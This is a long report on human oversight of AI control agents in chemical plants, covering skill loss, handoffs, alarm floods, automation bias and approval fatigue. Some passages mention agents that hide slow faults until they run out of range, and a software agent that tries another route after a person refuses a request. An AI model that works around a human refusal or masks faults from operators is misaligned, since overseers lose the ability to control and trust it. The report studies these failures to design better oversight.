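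Watching the automation is a poor substitute for running the plant. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned for permission to switch the AI off were in roughly this position.

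In 1983, automated plants could still rely on people who had learned to run them by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) makes a related criticism of current ideas of human control over AI, which assume that a person will always be able to take over.

### Skill loss and long waits

The most direct test of skill loss in process control comes from Lamar University, where James Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a debutaniser, a type of distillation column. The students then spent different lengths of time with advanced control switched on. In Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), Strobhar, whose consortium commissioned the study, says that the students lost about 10% of their skill after one week and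 about half after two, with accuracy falling from about 60% to 30%. Longer periods caused no further loss.

Strobhar expects working operators to score higher but show the same pattern. They may well keep their skills longer, since three weeks of training is very little compared with years at a console.

Many operators have had regular practice running plants without advanced control because it was often out of service. *Best practices improve control system performance*, in *Oil & Gas Journal*, reports older averages for the share of time it was in service, with 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in ethylene plants. At 77%, a controller is off for about 84 days a year. A more reliable agent would remove much of this unplanned practice.

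Waiting is a separate problem from lost skill. In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu had 36 people each watch a simulated nuclear reactor during a four-hour session. Each had to respond to one alarm by following a paper procedure designed to take about 20 minutes. The participants were 23 on average, had no nuclear experience and received 10 to 15 minutes of training.

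| Alarm sounded after | Cleared the alarm | Time left in the session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 hours | 11 of 12 (92%) | 150 minutes |
| 2.5 hours | 7 of 12 (58%) | 90 minutes |
| 3.5 hours | 4 of 12 (33%) | 30 minutes |

Part of the steep drop is probably because people who waited longer also had less time to finish. Those who succeeded took 51 minutes on average, so many in the last group would probably have failed however alert they were. The result at 2.5 hours is better evidence that waiting does harm, because the 90 minutes left should have been enough for most people.

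The experiment's clearest finding is that people with access to distractions cleared the alarm less often. Eight of the 18 people who could use the internet, phones or books cleared it, compared with 14 of the 18 who could not. The two groups had the same mix of alarm times, so the time limit doesn't explain the difference. However, the amount of attention people paid to the main display before the alarm did not predict how well they handled it.

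Researchers disagree about whether more automation makes professionals worse at handling failures. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues) describes a meta-analysis of 18 studies, most of them conducted outside realistic workplaces. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but when the automation failed, people performed worse and were less aware of the situation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) found no such trade-off among expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator.

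Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study tested the wrong kind of failure. A plant valve failed to close, but the computerised procedures helping the operators kept working. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt less involved when more was automated. Both results could be correct, because working automation may help operators handle a plant fault, whereas a handoff often happens because the automation can no longer handle the situation. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for complex workplaces.

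### Faults that automation hides

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. She wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements and to "fail obviously".

CSB's account of the Toledo refinery fire describes a similar case. For most of the time between 1:30 and 3:30 p.m., the valve that let naphtha out of the crude tower's overhead drum was nearly or fully open, but the drum's level was still above its highest alarm. The outlet flow had exceeded the meter's range, so the display could not show how much naphtha was leaving. CSB found that this misleading reading hid the loss of reliable control over the drum's level.

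Another automatic response kept the total flow steady while its contents changed. The night shift cut the light crude, which made up about a third of the tower's feed, and a pump automatically sped up to replace it with heavy crude. The new mixture reached the tower about 40 minutes later and upset it. Someone watching only the total feed would have had little warning.

A loop in manual can also go unnoticed. The Toledo sequence began when an operator partly closed a water valve on the same drum to send more water to another unit. The level control was in manual, so the valve did not reopen automatically as the water rose. A recently replaced instrument read only 69% when the water began to spill over. The old one would have read 100%, and nobody had told the operators about the difference.

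An agent might hide a slow fault. Suppose it controls the cooling of a reactor that gives off heat, runs at 80 °C and trips at 96 °C. Deposits gradually foul the cooler, and the agent compensates by opening the cooling-water valve by 5 percentage points an hour. After 12 hours, the valve has gone from 40% to fully open. The reactor is still at 80 °C and no temperature alarm has sounded, but the agent has nothing left to adjust and hands control back to the operator.

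The reactor then starts to warm. Heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, so the rise accelerates. The temperature is 1 °C above normal after 10 minutes, 2 °C after 20, 4 °C after 30 and 8 °C after 40. The reactor reaches 96 °C after 50 minutes and trips.

An ordinary temperature loop would hide the fouling in the same way. An agent with more options could hide it for longer, for example by cutting the feed once the valve was fully open. By the time the operator took over, the agent would already have used the easiest remedies.

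### How much time the operator has

A simple way to estimate the time left before a trip is

time to limit = remaining margin ÷ rate of change towards the limit

Alhazmi's agents received this figure for each measurement that had a trip limit, with the most urgent first. If the trend was too small to distinguish from noise, the summary listed the measurement as stable.

In the fouling example, the temperature doesn't change for 12 hours, so its time to limit gives no warning, but the valve position does. When the valve is 70% open and opening by 5 percentage points an hour, at that rate it will be fully open in (100 − 70) ÷ 5 = 6 hours. The table compares the temperature's time to limit, calculated from its change over the previous 10 minutes, with the actual time to the trip.

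| When the operator hears | Temperature | Time to limit from temperature | Actual time to trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valve reaches 70% | 80 °C | None (steady) | 6 hours 50 minutes |
| Valve is fully open | 80 °C | None (steady) | 50 minutes |
| 20 minutes later | 82 °C | 140 minutes | 30 minutes |
| High-temperature alarm at 88 °C | 88 °C | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |

With nearly seven hours, the crew could arrange to clean the cooler or plan a small production cut. With 50 minutes, an operator who needs 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process has only 20 to 35 minutes left to act. After the high-temperature alarm, the operator probably has to cut the feed before understanding the fault.

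The formula also overestimates the time here because it assumes a constant rate. At 82 °C it gives 140 minutes, nearly five times the real figure. A plant with accelerating reactions would need a forecast from a process model, or at least a large safety factor.

Many valves pass 70% without causing trouble, so a notice seven hours ahead should be an alert rather than an alarm. The formal handoff can come later, as long as the operator already knows about the problem.

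An agent could also call for help when it is unsure what to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed power-grid assistant that alerts operators in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. This works only if the agent's confidence drops when it is wrong. Alhazmi's agents could command an orderly shutdown, but none did, even in the three runs that tripped. A safer design also triggers a handoff on signals independent of the agent's judgement, such as a shrinking margin or a growing gap between predicted and measured values.

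### What a handoff must carry

The operator needs enough information to avoid accidentally repeating or undoing the agent's work. In the fouling example, suppose the agent has also just ordered a small feed cut. A useful handoff might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Authority | The operator now controls feed and cooling. The agent has stopped, and the automatic trips remain active. |
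| Time left | About 50 minutes to the temperature trip without the feed cut, according to the forecast. |
| Plant state | The reactor is at 80 °C with its cooling valve fully open. |
| Recent actions | The agent opened the valve from 40% to 100% over 12 hours. |
| Unfinished actions | A 5% feed cut takes effect in one minute unless the operator cancels it. |
| Diagnosis and doubts | The cooler is probably fouled. Warmer cooling water could look similar, and nobody has checked it. |

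A handover should first establish who has authority, because the operator and the agent can easily act on the same problem. If the agent has cut the feed by 5% and the operator unknowingly makes the same cut, the total reduction is about twice what was intended. Bainbridge describes research showing that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, they have the same trouble as a human team whose members are unsure who is responsible for what.

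Unfinished actions are easy to overlook. In Alhazmi's simulation, an accepted action took effect three minutes after the decision, so an agent could still change the plant after handing over control. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that designers of takeover controls must decide whether an agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how to roll back safely. Neither choice is always safe in a process plant. Stopping halfway through a pump changeover could leave both pumps off, and finishing a production cut could worsen a low level downstream.

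The operator also has to know about any control loops the agent switched on. In Alhazmi's test, the override loops stayed on for the rest of the run. An operator who didn't know they were on could raise production and then wonder why it fell again near the pressure limit.

An agent's report of plant state has to include more than a label for each unit. At Toledo, staff regarded the coker gas plant as bypassed, but the CSB found that its tower's gas inlet was still open, which left a path from the tower to the fuel gas drum. An agent that reported the unit only as "in bypass" would have passed on the same misunderstanding.

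The shift change at Toledo shows what can happen when useful information doesn't reach the next person. That afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting down the crude tower or circulating oil through it without fresh feed. They decided against both, but noted other steps to stabilise the tower, including lowering the furnace temperature. A participant wrote a summary email but never sent it, and the CSB found no evidence that anyone passed the guidance to the night shift. The night coordinator had "never seen it operate like that". One operator's handover instructions were to restore the tower's cooling flows.

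That handover was between people. A system that automatically recorded its actions would be less likely to omit them, but it could still give the operator a wrong diagnosis with great confidence. Alhazmi's primary model usually got its first diagnosis wrong, so a handoff should separate instrument readings from the agent's inferences.

### Handoffs during an alarm flood

An operator has the least time to absorb a handoff during an alarm flood, when an agent is also most likely to fail. Ten alarms at 49 seconds each already fill most of a 10-minute period. If the operator also needs three minutes to read a handoff and check the main displays, the total is

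(180 + 10 × 49) ÷ 600 = 1.12

or 12% more work than time. On the Toledo night shift, even the quietest 10 minutes before the fire had 24 alarms, which would have taken about 20 minutes at that pace.

Operators may also take control themselves when they are busiest. Bainbridge quotes an older study in which people let a computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Taking over can be the right decision, but it adds control work when the operator already can't keep up with the alarms. At Toledo, nearly everything was in manual control by the time the fuel gas drum was filling.

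A late handoff can achieve little, as the crude tower's overhead drum shows. At about 5:40 p.m., its level rose from 65% to 89% in under two minutes, or at least 12 points a minute. At that rate, the drum would have filled (100 − 68) ÷ 12 ≈ 2.7 minutes after reaching the high-level alarm at 68%. At 89%, less than a minute was left. The operators chose to route naphtha to the coker gas plant because the only other route was already at capacity.

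No AI agent was involved, but one that handed over control at 89% would have left them in much the same position. It might have helped more by warning them about the feed change half an hour earlier, before the level looked abnormal. When an upset moves this fast, the operator needs a prepared automatic response, because even a perfect handoff message would take too long to read.

### Practice and safe holding states

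Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Some companies have turned advanced control off for a week at a time, but that is expensive, and skills that fade within two weeks would need refreshing often. Strobhar suggests that one hour per shift might work, although nobody had tested this when he suggested it. On a 12-hour shift, the plant would lose the benefit of advanced control for about 8% of the time, and most of the practice would fall on calm days.

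Operators can practise handling upsets on a simulator. Toledo had one for at least one other unit but none for the crude tower, and CSB found that operators often qualified on that console with little experience of upsets. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends also teaching general problem-solving strategies. For an AI-controlled plant, exercises should begin partway through an upset, with the agent's setpoint changes already made and its diagnosis sometimes wrong, because starting only from a steady plant doesn't teach operators to take over during an upset.

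The best evidence is for moving the plant to a safe holding state. Chemical Processing reports that in the ethylene-plant test described earlier, an automatic "safe park" program cut the operator's moves from about 120 to eight and significantly reduced both perceived workload and the amount of gas the plant burned off. Adjusting alarms to the plant's state cut their number from about 250 to five and also lowered workload, but the plant burned off about as much gas as before.

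Flaring in this test lasted from the first alarm until the operator found the hidden valve failure, so the reduction in flaring suggests that operators found the failure sooner when they had less routine work. They already knew the safe park program, which had been at their site for years. The program worked every time, so the test doesn't show what happens if it fails.

A safe holding state also needs a clear rule for when to use it. After the fire, Toledo's new owner wrote a procedure that tells operators when to shut the crude tower down or put it on circulation. CSB concluded that this procedure would have required one of those steps before noon on the day of the fire, more than six hours before the naphtha ignited. Milford Haven had made the opposite kind of change, replacing an automatic pump-out with one that needed a person to act.

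After some faults, the agent cannot bring the plant to a holding state, as in the simulated condenser failures that no single permitted command could correct. Bainbridge advises automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. If a process can fail within seconds and no reliable automatic response exists, she would not build it unless the consequences of failure were acceptable.

The main reply to these worries is that a capable agent needs fewer handoffs. Alhazmi's agents prevented nearly all the trips that the ordinary loops could not prevent alone, although a cautious gate could increase handoffs again. Fewer handoffs can outweigh some loss of skill. Suppose an operator faces 10 upsets a year and mishandles 40% of them when in practice and 70% when out of practice. These rates are a crude guess based on the Lamar students' accuracy. Without an agent, the operator mishandles four upsets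 a year. If the agent deals with nine and hands over one, the operator is out of practice but mishandles an average of only 0.7 a year.

The comparison changes if the remaining upset is much more serious than the others. It would have happened without the agent too, but the out-of-practice operator is now 30 percentage points more likely to mishandle it. Each year the agent prevents 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 ordinary failures and adds 0.3 serious ones, so it does more harm than good if a serious failure costs more than 12 times as much as an ordinary one. Toledo's fire killed two people and caused about $597 million in damage and lost use, far more than 12 times the cost of most trips. Most mishandled upsets end in a trip rather than a fire, so the agent could still be worthwhile, but a plant that adopts one should focus its simulator training on the few upsets that could end like Toledo's.

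## How oversight weakens as AI alerts and approval requests multiply

Between handoffs, the operator still has to supervise the agents by reading their alerts and, in some designs, answering their approval requests. Oversight can fail because the operator runs out of time, stops believing the alerts, accepts proposals without checking them, or can't tell which agent changed what. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, security monitoring, software and laboratory simulations, so applying it to AI agents in process plants is an inference.

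### Running out of time

Suppose three agents work on the same plant section, one saving energy, one managing production and one handling faults. During an upset, each sends four approval requests in 10 minutes. A proper review takes 60 seconds, enough to read the proposal and look at a few trends. Ten alarms also sound, and each takes 19 seconds, the shortest average from the pipeline experiments. The total is

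3 × 4 × 60 + 10 × 19 = 720 + 190 = 910 seconds

The operator has 600 seconds, so the load is 1.52. The requests alone would take more than the whole period, but an ordinary alarm report would leave them out and show only 10 alarms in 10 minutes, just within the recommended limit. At 49 seconds per alarm, the estimate from filmed training for plant upsets, the alarms and requests together would take 1,210 seconds.

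If the operator deals with the alarms first, 410 seconds remain, enough to finish six of the 12 reviews. The other six requests go stale because the agents chose those actions for a plant state that has since changed. Each request therefore needs an expiry time and a safe default if nobody answers.

People often try to check every AI output, even when they have little time for each one. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

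*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review exists in name only once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle. It assumes that anyone can easily submit more, as with scientific papers. A company running a plant has more control over the volume, because it decides how many agents to install and how often each may request approval.

The backlog may never appear in a plant's records, because people can clear it by reading less. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who approved an AI assistant's everyday actions one at a time spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, the 12 requests would take 96 seconds and the total would fall to 286 seconds. The workload would look comfortable even though nobody had properly checked the proposals.

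### Alerts that operators stop believing

Even an accurate agent can produce mostly false alerts if upsets are rare. Suppose an agent checks the plant at regular intervals, and an upset is under way in 0.5% of the checks. The agent detects 95% of upsets and raises a false alert in 2% of the other checks. In 10,000 checks there are 50 upsets, which produce 47.5 real alerts on average, and 9,950 normal checks, which produce 199 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

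47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 199) ≈ 19%

The agent is right in 98% of its checks, but four out of five of its alerts are false. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

| Case | Real alerts per 10,000 checks | False alerts | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 48 | 199 | 19% |
| Agent detects every upset | 50 | 199 | 20% |
| False alerts in 0.5% of normal checks | 48 | 50 | 49% |
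| Upsets ten times rarer | 5 | 200 | 2% |
| Three agents, alert if any one detects an upset | 50 | 585 | 8% |
| Three agents, alert only if two agree | 50 | 12 | 81% |

Reducing false alerts helps much more than improving detection, which makes little difference. An agent that prevents nine out of ten upsets makes real ones rarer, so almost all the alerts the operator sees will be false unless the agent's false-alert rate falls too. The last two rows assume that the agents make independent mistakes. Agents that read the same faulty sensor will probably make the same mistake, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

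Security teams already work with similar proportions. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures showing that these teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't act on 67% of them, and consider 83% false. Analysts learn to ignore types of alert that usually have a harmless explanation. This is reasonable for any single alert, but they may also ignore the rare real one.

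A plant control room has far fewer signals than a large computer network. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates that checking every false alarm from such a network could take more than 37,000 analysts per shift, assuming each can investigate 12 alerts an hour. A plant operator can often compare an alert with a measurement on the same console. But the operator may have only minutes before a trip, so a few false alerts in that time can do harm.

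#### Response times in a children's hospital

Hospitals provide some of the best field measurements of how alarms that need no action affect people. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in a children's hospital. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on the general ward needed no action. The researchers then measured how quickly nurses outside the room responded to potentially critical alarms.

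| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Median response, intensive care | Median response, ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response time became ten times longer. On the ward, the median did not rise steadily, but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes in the highest group, compared with 18 in the lowest. The intensive-care figure for the highest group is based on only 27 alarms. The study was also too small to adjust for workload, and nurses whose patients set off many alarms may simply have been busier.

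A larger study by the same group did not find the effect. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the study covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 needed action. After the researchers accounted for other factors, the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two in 10.6 minutes. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other conditions.

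The larger study suggests that nurses judge which alarms are likely to matter, rather than becoming slower with each useless one. But it can't show that useless alarms are harmless, because all the nurses worked where more than 99% of alarms needed no action, and they may have come to distrust most alarms long before filming began.

A nurse also has to walk to a room, while an operator usually sits in front of the alarm list, so nurses' delays in minutes don't apply to a plant. Workload and an alert's apparent importance probably still affect how quickly an operator responds. An agent's alert is more likely to get a quick response if it names a serious consequence and previous alerts of that kind were correct.

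### Accepting proposals without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice over other information that contradicts it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran one of the experiments closest to control-room work, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with faults such as blocked valves and defective sensors. Fourteen worked without help, and the other 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed faults. For some of these students, the aid also recommended repairs, and for others it carried out the repair once they confirmed it.

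The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed the next one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 ordered the wrong repair, even though the researchers had warned them to check its diagnoses. Only one of the 14 students without the aid got the same fault wrong. The amount of automation made no significant difference.

Eleven of the 18 students who missed the mistake had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. A plant therefore can't assume that operators checked a proposal just because its logs show that they opened the right trend before approving it.

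An earlier experiment with a similar simulation found an even higher rate. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report that 74% of the 23 engineering students they analysed carried out a wrong repair. Half the students had seen the aid miss faults during training. Of these, 18% overlooked the next fault it missed, compared with 80% of the others, but they were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Previous work by the same group had found that training with wrong diagnoses made people check later diagnoses more carefully. Operators who will supervise an agent should therefore practise with both missed upsets and bad proposals.

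#### Experts doing their own work

Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

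Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make the mistakes caused by wrong advice more common, but it appeared to make them larger.

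The type of participant and task explains some of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task that matched their real work. People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both US military cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

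Experienced operators with time to investigate would therefore probably accept fewer wrong proposals than the students did. An alarm flood takes away much of that advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. On a console, rejecting a proposal should take no more steps than accepting it.

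#### Approving one request after another

The plant-like experiments each involved only one wrong diagnosis, so studies of software agents are better evidence about long runs of approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

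Anthropic was testing its own product, and its automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a special environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than an operator. The decline over a session may also be partly due to differences between people, if those who approved requests quickly also saw more of them. But the catch rate was only 17% near the start, so fatigue can't be the whole problem.

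Participants did better in Yan's study, in which 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Some of these looked helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. An agent's unneeded setpoint change could easily look helpful too.

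Poorly written requests make checking harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with software agents and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. Of those, 80 involved users who had let the agent proceed without asking, and 31 involved requests that did not make the action's effect clear. A plant request that reads only "lower level setpoint to 52" also leaves the effect unclear. It should include which vessel the change affects, how close the forecast comes to a trip, and what will happen without the change.

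Skipping a check can be a sensible use of time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example where a full check takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes 600, so checking saves time only if more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of drafts contain an error. Similarly, suppose a 60-second review in a plant costs $1.67 of an operator's time and prevents a $20,000 plant stop whenever the proposal is bad. In calm conditions, the review is worthwhile if more than one proposal in 12,000 is bad. A plant that relies on approval during alarm floods needs these reviews when they are most expensive. The same minute might then carry a 1% chance of missing something else that stops the plant, which adds $200 to the review's cost and makes it worthwhile only if more than about 1% of proposals are bad.

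### Losing track of which agent changed what

Suppose the heated vessel is getting colder. In the past 10 minutes, the energy agent has lowered the temperature setpoint, the production agent has raised the feed rate, and the fault agent has changed the vent pressure. An operator who reverses the feed change might stop the cooling for a while but leave its main cause in place. If the agents have made 12 changes in total, any of 66 pairs of changes might also have caused the problem together.

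Alhazmi's test showed how five moves by one agent, each accepted individually, could drain a vessel. Three agents could do the same with one or two moves each, and each agent's record would look harmless on its own.

Direct evidence about this failure in control rooms is scarce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "observability debt" for the general problem that people may find an error late or blame the wrong step if a system doesn't record which steps depend on which. A time-stamped list of setpoint changes helps, but each entry also needs the agent's reason, the readings it used and the earlier changes it was responding to.

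More information doesn't necessarily help people find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that uses a computer. A new display made participants more confident in their decisions but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. In a control room, such a display could do more harm than good, because a confident operator may stop looking for mistakes.

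The display in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links each proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. This seems better suited to a plant than a chronological list, because the operator mainly needs to know what the latest change will do in combination with the earlier ones.

Plants also need to record refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports an interview with a software practitioner who had refused several requests, only to see the agent try another approach. A refusal should apply to the goal as well as the command, and to every agent. If an operator rejects one agent's feed cut, another agent shouldn't be able to reduce production through a different setpoint.

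### What the remedies can do

#### Counting agent messages in alarm limits

When a plant counts its alarms, it should include approval requests that have a deadline. By that count, the operator in the earlier example received 22 messages, not 10, in 10 minutes. Measuring handling time would be better still, because a request may take much longer than a simple alarm. Under the 80% workload limit, five alarms at 49 seconds each leave time for three one-minute requests in a 10-minute period, while ten alarms leave time for none.

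A company that sets the limit still has to decide what the agents should do once they reach it. They could take no new action, make only changes that engineers have approved in advance, or move the plant to a safe holding state. A company could meet the limit by letting agents act without approval more often, which would improve the workload figures without making the plant safer.

#### One queue for all agents

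A shared queue can remove duplicates, put urgent requests first and reveal conflicting proposals. It doesn't shorten the reviews by itself, so 12 separate requests would still take 720 seconds. But if software combined them into four joint proposals, each needing 90 seconds, the reviews would take 360 seconds. Handling ten alarms at 19 seconds each would bring the total to 550 seconds, just within the available time.

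Combining requests also makes it easier to approve a bad change hidden among good ones. The queue should combine only actions that serve the same purpose and let the operator reject one without rejecting the rest.

#### Reviewing only above a risk level

This remedy can save the most time, but people don't necessarily make better decisions when they get fewer requests. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of those seven actions, no better than participants who reviewed all 18. But a session with 18 requests is short, and cutting hundreds of requests to ten might help more.

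Letting users write their own rules worked worse. A third group could tell the assistant to allow, refuse or ask about each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions beyond the task, participants approved two-thirds of them. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of such actions, although some of its members joined after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison with the other groups less reliable. Plant engineers should set these rules in a review like alarm rationalisation, when there is time to discuss each one.

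An agent also has to identify which of its proposals are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much review an agent will need. A plant would require much higher reliability, and probably more review.

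The risk level should depend on the total change since the last review. Otherwise, several agents could make a large change through small moves that each fall below the level. Asking for approval of a plan instead of each step may also help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference may be because plans are more often worth changing, but a plan at least gives the reviewer something substantial to judge.

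A request can offer several options instead of a single action to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool used in an electricity grid control room, which gives operators evidence for and against several options. This makes it harder for operators to approve the first suggestion without thinking, but comparing options takes time, so the approach suits slow decisions better than an alarm flood.

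#### Silence when no action is needed

When an agent concludes that the control loops can handle a disturbance, it should usually log that conclusion without messaging the operators. Notices such as "no action required" train operators to ignore the agent. Operators should still be able to read the log, and a small status display can show that the agent is working.

An agent compensating for a slow fault, such as the fouled cooler, should still report when it has used up a large part of its remaining range.

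#### Audits after the fact

An engineer who isn't running the plant can review an agent's actions without alarms competing for their attention. If 1% of actions are bad, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Reviewing them at a minute each takes five hours. A reviewer who recognises only half of the bad actions needs a sample twice as large for the same chance of catching one.

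Audits can find repeated mistakes and show whether the risk level is right. They can't recover vented gas or prevent a trip, so they suit small changes that the control loops or operator can reverse. Conklin and colleagues propose that submarine crews do less low-value review when they are busy, keep every decision for later audit, and still review a regular sample. They also suggest this approach for industrial control, but it is only a proposal.

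### When an agent lowers the total load

A good agent could avoid much of this problem by preventing alarms. If an operator spends 49 seconds on each alarm and 60 on each request, a request saves time if it prevents at least two alarms. Suppose a stopped pump would set off 12 alarms, but an agent asks to start the spare pump after the first three. The operator spends 3 × 49 + 60 = 207 seconds, instead of 588 on all 12 alarms. An agent with permission to start the spare itself would save another minute.

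The same agent could add work on a quiet day. With one alarm every 10 minutes, it can save at most 49 seconds of alarm handling in each 10-minute period, so even one request per period adds more work than the agent saves, unless it also removes a routine task. The agent would have to prevent 15 alarms to offset the time spent on the 12 requests in the earlier example.

Automated help has reduced the load in some studies. AI support prevented some alarms in the formaldehyde-plant experiment, and the aid in the life-support simulation lowered workload. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI tool cut the time people took to check legal documents by 24–34%. There was no evidence that they missed more defects, but there were few to find. Legal reviewers don't have alarms sounding while they read, so the saving may be smaller in a control room.

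An imperfect aid can improve decisions overall. Manzey and colleagues found that students diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly without an aid and almost all of them when the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, 57% of students still got the diagnosis right. If those rates held, the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 21% of the time. But the 57% comes from one unusual fault, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety if the aid's mistakes are concentrated in the most dangerous upsets. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that people tend to catch fewer failures when automation is more reliable.

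To find out whether its agents help, a plant would have to measure more than the number of alarms.

| Possible failure | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Too little time | Seconds spent on alarms and agent messages in each 10-minute period, and requests that expired |
| Disbelief | Share of alerts that needed action, and response time to those alerts |
| Approval without checking | Share of deliberately wrong proposals that operators reject, early and late in a shift |
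| Confusion about changes | Time taken to find the change behind an unexpected reading, and how often the answer is right |

Operators could face the same upsets on a training simulator with the agents on and off, and deliberately wrong proposals could be tested there safely. Peaks matter more than the average, as they do with alarm rates.

The test also has to last long enough for operators' habits to change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithm advice dealt with this. They recommend starting and stopping the advice at different times for different people. Suppose operators miss 20% of simulated upsets without an agent. With the agent, they miss 10% in the first week and 16% after six months. When it is then switched off, they miss 28%. Habituation has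 cut the agent's benefit from 10 points to 4, and operators have become 8 points worse at working without it. A one-week trial would have found only the 10-point improvement.

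## Independent protection and the rules on AI in plant control

An overloaded operator may miss a critical alarm, so plants need protection that works without the operator, as HSE recommended in its 1997 report on Milford Haven. Engineers have a standard method for deciding how far to rely on each safeguard, and they can also use it to decide how far to rely on an AI agent.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

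Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) starts with an event that could lead to an accident and estimates how often it happens. It then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), by the method's originators, estimates that companies have carried out several million of these analyses and says that many abuses of the method are now ingrained in the chemical industry.

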